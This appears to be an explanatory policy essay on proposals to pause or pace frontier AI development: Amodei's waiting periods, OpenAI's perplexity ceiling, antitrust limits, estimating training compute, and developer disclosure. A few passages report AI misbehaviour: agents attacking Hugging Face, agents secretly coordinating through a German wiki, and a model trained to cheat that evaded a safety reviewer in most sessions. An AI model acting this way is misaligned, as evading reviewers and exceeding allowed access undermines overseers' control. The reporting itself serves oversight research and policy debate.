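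Anthropic pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It presented the policy as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. The policy used AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels of virus laboratories. In April 2024, according to Futurism's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able*, Amodei said the world was at level 2. Level 4 would include models that greatly increased the military capabilities of a state such as North Korea, and models that could copy themselves and survive "in the wild", which he thought might arrive anywhere from 2025 to 2028.

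The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is a real example of the prisoner's dilemma. The leading American companies are so close together that Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, and its commitment to pause now applies mainly when pausing would put it at little disadvantage.

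### From a staff petition to a draft law

A company that won't stop alone may still agree to slow down if everyone else does too. Two months after the letter, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, backed by a new international organisation, but it gave no figure for the limit.

The idea returned in July 2026 in "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask anyone to pause or to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and senior researchers at Meta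 and Google DeepMind.

The signatories agreed on less than the list of names suggests. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. The signatures show that many people inside the companies want a way to slow or stop development, but give little indication of when they would use it.

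Amodei's September essay was more specific, with three steps:

1. Companies give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that outsiders can check whether they are keeping their commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* gives an example of the second step. If a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that it met set alignment standards before going further. Companies might also limit training compute, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

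Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The company said in its share prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

By 30 November, Amodei wanted Congress to act, and his second essay set out five principles for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
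2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A new model would have to wait before helping to build its successor.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would limit the computing power that companies spend on raising capabilities, or block models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety.

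UA.News reports that Amodei prefers the second version of the fifth principle, in which an agency sets the thresholds. The government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. This amounts to a conditional pause, although Amodei opposes pausing. It would restore by law roughly what Anthropic had dropped from its own policy, and the company's reason for dropping it would mostly disappear because the law would also bind its American rivals.

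### Making a new model wait

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and speed up their chips, and Amodei does not object to that. He wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

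How much this slows a company down depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose the next model needs *W* days of research at the speed the old model allows, and the new model makes research *s* times faster. If the company has to wait *w* days first, and *w* is no longer than *W*, the research takes

*w* + (*W* − *w*) ÷ *s* days

The delay is therefore *w* × (1 − 1/*s*). With *W* at 120 days, an invented figure, the next model takes this long:

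| New model speeds up research by | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 96 days | 99 days | 108 days | 114 days |
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

The rule delays AI development only slightly while AI helps a little with the work, and much more once AI does most of it. Because the delay grows automatically, no one has to decide when self-improvement has become dangerous. Amodei compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

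Anthropic adopted a shorter version right away. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making upcoming models more capable, The Business Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic might lengthen the delay, according to The Straits Times' article of the same title.

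Lifland likes waiting periods and wants longer ones. The AI Futures Project's model suggests that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

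The exemption for safety, alignment and security work may be the best part of the plan. For two weeks, or two or three months, safety researchers would have the strongest model while capabilities researchers used the old one. Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers suggests they could get a lot done in that time. But the exemption is also the easiest part to abuse. Training on human feedback made language models both better behaved and far more useful, so a team could describe much of its ordinary work as alignment. UA.News calls the exceptions narrow, but somebody would have to check what the model was working on.

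### A ceiling on intelligence

Altman and Brockman set out their limits on superintelligence in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The first test would be whether people can monitor the model, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

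Their reasoning differs from Amodei's. They argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not be enough to remove the ceiling. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety and human capabilities grew, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable with AI becoming.

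Pachocki had proposed the measure eight days earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

OpenAI tests its models on a sample of its own internal code, and a lower score means better predictions. The third column below converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. For example, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69.

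| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Not yet reached | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New capabilities, which he cannot predict |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He did not propose a number. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the proposed limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*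 adds that the plan does not specify what the milestone is, how to measure it, or who would verify it. OpenAI's later statement did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

Companies' scores are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. One company's model might split a 1,000-byte passage into 250 tokens and score 0.80 per token, while another's splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.00. Multiplying each score by the number of tokens gives 200 for both, so the two models predict the passage equally well. Yet their scores differ by more than twice the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

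Dividing by bytes instead of tokens fixes this, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested doing so. But companies would also need to use the same test text, and a company whose training data resembled that text would have an advantage. Microsoft has made one direct comparison with OpenAI, because it uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman called this access a special case.

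Even a perfect comparison would leave out much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity measures pretraining, and Pachocki concedes that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without improving its score. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's score (lower is better) would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including reasoning models.

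Perplexity does have an advantage over a limit on compute, because it reflects gains from better algorithms in pretraining, which a compute limit misses. Its best use may be as an early warning. Mowshowitz thinks the change from one model to the next within a company would be worth knowing even if scores can't be compared between companies.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

OpenAI's ceiling and Amodei's second step both require competitors to limit themselves together, which may violate American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explains, courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

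A joint promise to slow down could look like a restriction on output, because each company would be agreeing to supply less or to supply later. If a court decided that restricting output was the agreement's only purpose, a safety motive probably would not make it lawful. An agreement to fund safety research together, while each company sets its own timetable, would look very different. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that the laboratories had put themselves in a difficult position by how they framed the idea. They could have emphasised shared safety protocols and let slower releases follow as a side effect.

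Other specialists are less worried. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, and that the law protects restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project. Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the same division, warns instead that companies might agree not to improve their safety measures. European carmakers paid about $1 billion in fines after working together on emissions technology and then agreeing not to do better than the law required. A shared AI safety standard therefore carries less legal risk if it is a minimum that any company may exceed.

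Companies already face this risk. On 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's first essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit against the four companies. Four chatbot subscribers claim that the slowdown would make their paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They accept that AI should slow down for safety, but object to companies arranging it privately. They also date the alleged coordination to the July statement, although the statement was only a request for tools.

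Companies cannot easily look up what the law permits, either. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and that officials had not replaced them by the summer of 2026. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) notes that Amodei asked for a waiver to let the laboratories discuss joint limits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

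Antitrust law is not a problem for a company that slows down on its own, or for companies that obey an act of Congress. Anthropic can keep its 14-day wait without asking anyone, but it might be taken to court if it agreed with OpenAI and Google that all three would wait 14 days.

### Should a pause come first?

Amodei opposes a pause because he fears authoritarian states would build AI first, thinks the benefits of AI are great, and believes companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". This is also a conditional pause, but he names no danger sign that would let outsiders tell when Anthropic ought to stop.

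His strategy also depends on keeping Anthropic near the front. In what he calls a Race to the Top, the company adopts a responsible practice that attracts recruits, which pushes rivals to copy it. He admits that this works best for the leader and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, which makes the race a bad tradeoff. The strategy explains why Anthropic would be reluctant to stop alone, but it is a much weaker objection to a pause that stops everyone, because Anthropic would keep its place.

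The AI Futures Project wants to halt AI research and development as soon as possible, and then negotiate. For any slower regime that follows, it would rather limit the computing power used for AI research than use Amodei's capability thresholds. Lifland expects disputes over which models to block because the science of risk assessment is immature, though he would still rather the government than the companies make those decisions. Officials can enforce a compute limit without judging whether a model is safe.

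Stopping only at set limits is much less disruptive than slowing down if people can recognise a dangerous model in time, because everything else can continue. But so far people have been bad at recognising danger in advance. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which score, and OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would attack Hugging Face. It is better to start with waiting periods and compute limits, because they can begin before anyone has a reliable test of danger. Thresholds for stopping could follow as the tests improve.

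Amodei's reasons concern whether a pause is desirable, and they do little to show that it is infeasible. President Trump has called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, which is a clear political obstacle to a pause, but Amodei's own bill would face the same obstacle.

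## How do outsiders work out what is being trained?

On 10 February 2023, nearly six weeks before the pause letter, Morgan Stanley analysts were estimating how much money the chipmaker Nvidia would make from ChatGPT. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4, but the analysts wrote in a research note, "We think that GPT 5 is currently being trained on 25k GPUs". *Analysts positive on NVIDIA's ChatGPT, AI opportunity* (Boughedda, 2023) reports that they valued the hardware at about $225 million.

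The analysts had used Nvidia's financial data on graphics card sales, according to The Decoder. Ten days later the newsletter *The Memo* (2023) repeated their guess as fact under the heading "GPT-5 is now training". An early draft of the pause letter then asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", as Wired reported in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*. The drafters may have got the claim about GPT-5 from the bank or from someone in the industry.

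OpenAI told Wired in March that it was not currently training GPT-5, and the final letter left the phrase out. In April, Sam Altman complained about the letter's early version at an MIT event and said of GPT-5, "We are not and won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). In May he told a Senate committee under oath that OpenAI had no plans to train "what will be GPT-5" in the next six months. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus, who was sitting beside him, wrote in *What if GPT-5 didn’t meet expectations?* that the remark had puzzled him for months. In June, Altman said the company was "nowhere close" to starting.

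### What OpenAI was training

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022. Around the end of that year, its engineers began work on a model code-named Arrakis, which they hoped would make ChatGPT cheaper to run, according to The Information. By the middle of 2023, the company had scrapped the launch because Arrakis ran less efficiently than expected. If Morgan Stanley was right that OpenAI was using thousands of chips in February 2023, some of them may have been used for Arrakis.

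The Wall Street Journal gave different dates in a December 2024 report, quoted at length in *GPT-5*, a commentator's running compilation of news and rumours about the model. The newspaper said that OpenAI started the Arrakis training run in mid-2023, partly to test a design for a bigger project called Orion. The run was so slow that a larger one looked likely to take an extremely long time and cost far too much. The two reports may describe different stages of the same project, or one may have the dates wrong. In both, OpenAI trained a new model in 2023.

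According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, the Journal treated Orion and GPT-5 as the same project and wrote that OpenAI had been working on it since GPT-4 came out. After some smaller runs in early 2024, researchers began a large one in May and expected it to last until November. OpenAI (2024) more or less announced this run on 28 May, when it mentioned in a post about a new safety committee that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". It gave no name, size or end date.

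OpenAI's staff later gave dates that roughly fit. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of a company video, they said the project had begun about two years before the video and about a year before the training run. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so planning probably began in the first half of 2023 and the main run about a year later.

None of this shows that Altman lied. Planning a model is different from training it, and the mid-2023 run tested a design for Orion but did not train Orion itself. His Senate answer covered the period up to mid-November 2023, and the large run began six months after that period ended.

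### Why the denial settled so little

Altman was denying that OpenAI was training a model with a particular name, and OpenAI chooses its names late. Two former employees cited in *The $19.6 billion pivot* (Kahn, 2025) said that Orion was originally going to be GPT-5. It didn't improve enough on GPT-4, so OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5. Altman said in September 2024 that the company had also considered calling o1, its first reasoning model, GPT-5. According to the Journal, executives decide whether a model deserves the name largely on gut feeling. The model released as GPT-5 in August 2025 was neither Orion nor o1.

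The pause letter applied to any model more powerful than GPT-4, whatever its name. Arrakis may or may not have been more powerful, since its main purpose was to be cheaper. OpenAI was also developing models that reason step by step. Its research chief told Big Technology in early 2025 that this had been a major focus for the past one and a half to two years, so the work was under way by some time in 2023. SiliconANGLE noted in April 2023 that Altman had not said OpenAI was pausing work on other models.

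He also could speak only for OpenAI. Google was developing Gemini, and The Decoder wrote in May 2023 that Google should have the most powerful system by the end of the year if GPT-5 was at least six months away. Neither Google nor Microsoft answered Wired's questions about the letter.

OpenAI could truthfully have said every month in 2023 that it was not training GPT-5, whether or not it was keeping to the pause. A better question would have been whether any company was training a model with more than a stated number of FLOP. No company had to disclose this, so outsiders had to estimate the answer.

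### Estimating from the model

For an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. To process one token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. A dense model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

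6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule is accurate enough for most purposes, but an outsider seldom has the two numbers that go into it. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute even from its technical report on the model. Kahn reports that outside experts have estimated as many as 1.8 trillion parameters, and the Journal gave an estimate of 13 trillion tokens. Putting both into the formula gives

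6 × 1.8 × 10¹² × 1.3 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is seven times Epoch AI's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵, probably because GPT-4 is not dense. The compilation *GPT-5* describes it as a "mixture of experts", a model made of many parts, only a few of which process each token. For such a model, the formula should count only the parameters used for each token. If Epoch AI's figure and the 13 trillion tokens are both right, GPT-4 uses about 260 billion parameters per token, a seventh of its total.

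An outsider who heard an accurate leak about GPT-4's total size could therefore still have overestimated its training compute sevenfold. The number of tokens in the dataset can also be misleading, because compute depends on the total tokens processed, and developers often train on the same good text several times.

### Estimating from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the run. The useful speed is the chips' top speed times their utilisation, the fraction of it that they actually achieve. They lose the rest waiting for data, waiting for each other, or standing idle while engineers fix something. As an illustration, take 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds):

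10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Outsiders can look up a chip's peak speed, but they usually have to guess the utilisation and the length of the run.

| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is more than three times the lowest, even though everyone agrees on the number of chips. If the chip count could also be off by 50% in either direction, the range widens to between about 0.8 and 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a pause banned runs above 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an outsider who knew that a company owned 100,000 such chips and used them all on one run for two to four months still couldn't tell whether it had broken the rule.

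SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* narrows the guesswork somewhat. It estimated that training large language models could use at most about 60% of the peak speed of Nvidia's A100 chips, even with every technique developed in 2022. The average over a whole run may be much lower. OpenAI's staff said in their video that new hardware fails often early in a run and becomes more reliable later. Peak speed also varies, because many chips can do about twice as many operations a second with less precise numbers, and outsiders may not know what precision a developer used.

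The same arithmetic casts doubt on the Morgan Stanley note. Its figures come to $9,000 per GPU, which suggests A100s, since H100s cost far more. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 of them would have done about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. A run with ten times GPT-4's compute would have taken the same chips about two years. The bank could have been right about the chips, but they were much better suited to training another model of GPT-4's size than one trained with far more compute.

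The pause letter would have forbidden training any model even slightly more powerful than GPT-4. If the limit had been set at GPT-4's training compute, 25,000 A100s could have crossed it in about eleven weeks.

### Data centres and electricity

A very large training run needs a data centre full of chips. Satellite images can show the building going up, along with its cooling equipment and grid connection, well before anyone trains a model there, which gives outsiders some warning. OpenAI's staff said they had planned GPT-4.5 knowing that a big new cluster was on the way. Mikhail Parakhin, then a Microsoft executive, wrote in August 2024 that a meaningfully better model should be at least 20 times bigger, which would mean about a year or more to build a new data centre and at least six months of training.

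Outsiders can estimate roughly how many chips a building could hold from its power supply. Kahn reported that the first cluster of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, would have up to 2 million GPUs and need one gigawatt. That works out at 500 watts per GPU. A few months later, OpenAI said it would have more than five gigawatts of Stargate capacity in development, for more than 2 million chips, or about 2,500 watts each. A one-gigawatt site could therefore hold 2 million chips based on the first figures, or 400,000 based on the second. The lower count is more believable, because a modern AI chip can draw more than 500 watts, not including networking and cooling.

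Even an exact count of the chips would not show what they were doing. They might be training a model, running a finished one to answer users' questions (called inference), or running hundreds of small experiments. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI said it had begun "early training and inference workloads" on new equipment at its site in Abilene, Texas, and was using the capacity for research on its next generation of models.

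A developer can spread a training run over several sites, so an outsider who looks only at the largest site may underestimate the largest run. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5 and "we had to go to multicluster training".

A sudden halt in construction is also hard to interpret. In February 2025, the financial firm TD Cowen claimed that Microsoft had cancelled some American data centre leases, and people speculated that the industry was rethinking how it builds AI. Microsoft replied that it had added more capacity in the previous year than in any earlier year, and still planned to spend $80 billion. A company might give up a lease because it is slowing down or because it has found a better site.

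### Money and chip sales

Spending puts a ceiling on compute. The Journal reported that a six-month training run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing. If a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $2 an hour, which is only an assumption, half a billion dollars buys 250 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation that is

2.5 × 10⁸ × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At $4 an hour, the result is half as much. The $500 million is an estimate based on other estimates of what training involves, so this calculation partly repeats someone else's guess.

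Outsiders see a company's total spending more often than the cost of a single training run. The total includes the cost of serving customers and of failed runs. OpenAI made at least two large attempts to train Orion, according to the Wall Street Journal, and both fell short of what the researchers wanted. Dividing total spending by the price of compute would therefore overestimate the compute used to train the final model, perhaps by a lot.

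Chip sales are even less direct evidence, because many of the chips go to cloud companies that rent them out. They can show that the industry is getting more computing power, but they are a poor guide to what one laboratory is doing in a particular month, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Morgan Stanley used sales data to conclude that GPT-5 was in training. In November 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, said OpenAI had hardly started training GPT-5, because production problems at the chipmaker TSMC had slowed deliveries of H100s. Later accounts suggest that DARPA was nearer the truth, though perhaps not for the right reason, since OpenAI's researchers were also unhappy with their design and data.

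Outsiders sometimes infer what is being trained from a single machine. In October 2024, OpenAI posted a picture of an early Nvidia B200 system that had just arrived at its office. The compilation *GPT-5* reasoned that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on H100s, so the new chips must be for training GPT-6. The picture showed that OpenAI had received the system, but not how OpenAI would use it.

### Staff and leaks

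Outsiders can sometimes learn what a company is training from people who have worked there. When the engineer Rohan Pandey left OpenAI in April 2025, four months before GPT-5 came out, he announced that he had helped to train "GPT-5 and future models". This is good evidence that training had begun on GPT-5 and a later model, but it doesn't show how large either model was or whether training had finished.

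Hiring can show what sort of work a company is doing. The Journal reported that OpenAI was paying people to write new software and solve mathematics problems for Orion to learn from, because its researchers thought the public internet did not have enough good data. An outsider who noticed the hiring could have guessed that OpenAI was short of data, but not how large the model was, since a company needs such people for small models as well as large ones. Departures are weaker evidence. More than two dozen senior or long-serving people left OpenAI in 2024, and many probably just took better offers.

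Leaks provided most of the useful detail about Arrakis and Orion, but usually long after the event. The Information reported on Arrakis after OpenAI had dropped it. The Journal described Orion's May 2024 training run that December, after the run was due to finish. A six-month pause would be over by the time a story like that appeared.

Anonymous leakers are quicker, but their claims are harder to judge. According to The Decoder, a leaker called FeltSteam described OpenAI's Arrakis project before the press did, saying it would produce text, images and video and come out the following year. The project was real, but OpenAI had cancelled it. FeltSteam also suggested that Arrakis might be a system for making more efficient models rather than a single model. From that description, it would be hard to decide whether it counted as a model more powerful than GPT-4.

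Business partners accidentally reveal information too, but some of them are confused. In November 2023, Coca-Cola's global marketing chief said the company had made a Diwali campaign with GPT-5. He had probably mixed it up with the version of GPT-4 that could read images. OpenAI was still planning GPT-5, so anyone who believed him would have wrongly thought it was finished.

Combining several of these clues does not necessarily help. In March 2024, the compilation *GPT-5* predicted that GPT-5 would finish training on 15 March. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI would not start training it for six months, and the prediction assumed that training had started soon after that and would take 120 days. In fact, the large Orion run had not yet begun. Altman had given only the earliest date on which training might start, and the prediction treated it as the approximate start date.

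### Scores and prices

Once a model is public, anyone can test it. Benchmark scores are the best of these signals for showing what a model can do, but they come late, if at all. GPT-4's came more than six months after OpenAI finished training it.

Scores are also an unreliable guide to training compute. OpenAI staff said GPT-4.5 took hundreds of people and nearly all of the company's effort, yet Gary Marcus called it "a nothing burger", and Fortune (2025) reported that it lacked a clear improvement across the board. Someone judging by its scores alone could easily have concluded that the training run was fairly modest.

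Its price was more informative. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens, 15 times the price of its earlier model GPT-4o, and $150 per million output tokens, ten times as much. Lockwood thinks this probably reflects the model's size, which is reasonable because a model with more active parameters costs more to run. But prices also include whatever profit the company wants, and even an exact parameter count would not be enough, because the formula also uses the number of training tokens, which doesn't affect the cost of running the finished model.

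### How good are the published estimates?

Epoch AI publishes estimates of the training compute used for many models and says how confident it is in them. Its rough estimate for GPT-5 is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times its figure for GPT-4. Such estimates are useful for judging the trend over several years, but much less so for deciding whether a particular model crosses a compute threshold, because they could well be two or three times too high or too low.

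Outsiders' estimates for GPT-5 differ widely. The compilation *GPT-5* estimates that the model has between 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters and was trained on about 114 trillion tokens. If all those parameters were active, the formula would give between 2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from three to more than thirty times Epoch AI's figure. Part of the gap probably comes from counting parameters that the model does not use on every token. Even so, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed GPT-5 under Epoch AI's estimate but not under this one.

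Epoch AI also found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it came out later and is more capable. This fits what people in the industry were saying in early 2025. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Kahn that most companies saw "lower hanging fruit" in reasoning models than in ever larger pretraining runs. OpenAI could have agreed in February 2025 never to exceed the compute it had used for GPT-4.5, and still have released GPT-5 that summer.

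Training compute is harder to estimate for the closed models of 2026, because the basic formula leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. Each token a model writes while attempting a task takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from that token takes about six more.

Pretraining a hypothetical model with 300 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens would use 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the model then generated 20 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning and learned from all of them, that would use another 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outsider who knew the exact size of the model and its pretraining data would still miss nearly half the total. Little of the reinforcement learning would be visible from outside, because the developer could do it on chips it already had, in data centers already running.

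## What do developers publish, and what must they disclose?

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the pause letter, with a 98-page paper, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The paper gives the model's results on more than 30 examinations and coding tests, including 77% on the theory part of an advanced sommelier exam. It contains little about how OpenAI made the model. It describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the makeup of the dataset and the training method.

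The GPT-4 Technical Report gave two reasons for withholding details about the model's architecture and training, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", and explained neither. OpenAI also planned to share more technical details with some outside advisers, who could help it weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI itself knew a good deal about GPT-4 long before training ended. It had trained a series of small models and fitted a curve to their results:

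loss = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is the training compute, the loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that OpenAI estimated from the small models. Shortly after the GPT-4 run began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the final loss. The prediction was accurate, even though none of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The published charts use GPT-4's own compute as the unit, so readers can calculate how much compute the models used relative to each other, but not the total for any of them.

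OpenAI wrote that it would register predictions of a model's capabilities before starting future large training runs, and that it hoped this would become a common goal. If developers published such predictions, outsiders would learn that a run was coming.

### System cards and risk reports

Developers now write much more about safety than about how they build their models. A large developer usually publishes a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a system card for each new model. Amodei wants the law to also require regular risk reports that describe a company's overall position. Anthropic already writes these and published a redacted one for August 2026.

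Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes in his September essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who reviews AI companies' documentation every week, argues that a long document can still be incomplete. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) thought Amodei's admission helped her case more than anything she had published that year.

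Ball's better example comes from OpenAI, whose agents had used a dormant German wiki to coordinate with each other. The public heard about it from independent researchers, not from the company. In her other example, Anthropic's researchers had trained a model to cheat. When run in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, it tried to get around the safety reviewer in up to 86% of sessions. Ball admits that they did this on purpose, and that the version they started from tried the same thing in at most 2% of sessions. Anthropic published the result on a research blog, but Claude Code's security page for users still described only attacks from outside. Anthropic didn't hide the result, but few users would have found it.

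System cards are also tied to releases. OpenAI scrapped Arrakis before launch, so there was no release to prompt a card. The same is true of any model a company trains and keeps for itself.

### Scoring the companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their flagship models. Of the indicators, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports on themselves. Six, including Anthropic, did not, so the researchers gathered information on those six by hand and with the help of an AI agent.

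The average score was 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that those two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

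Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Most companies publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a good result comes from memorization.

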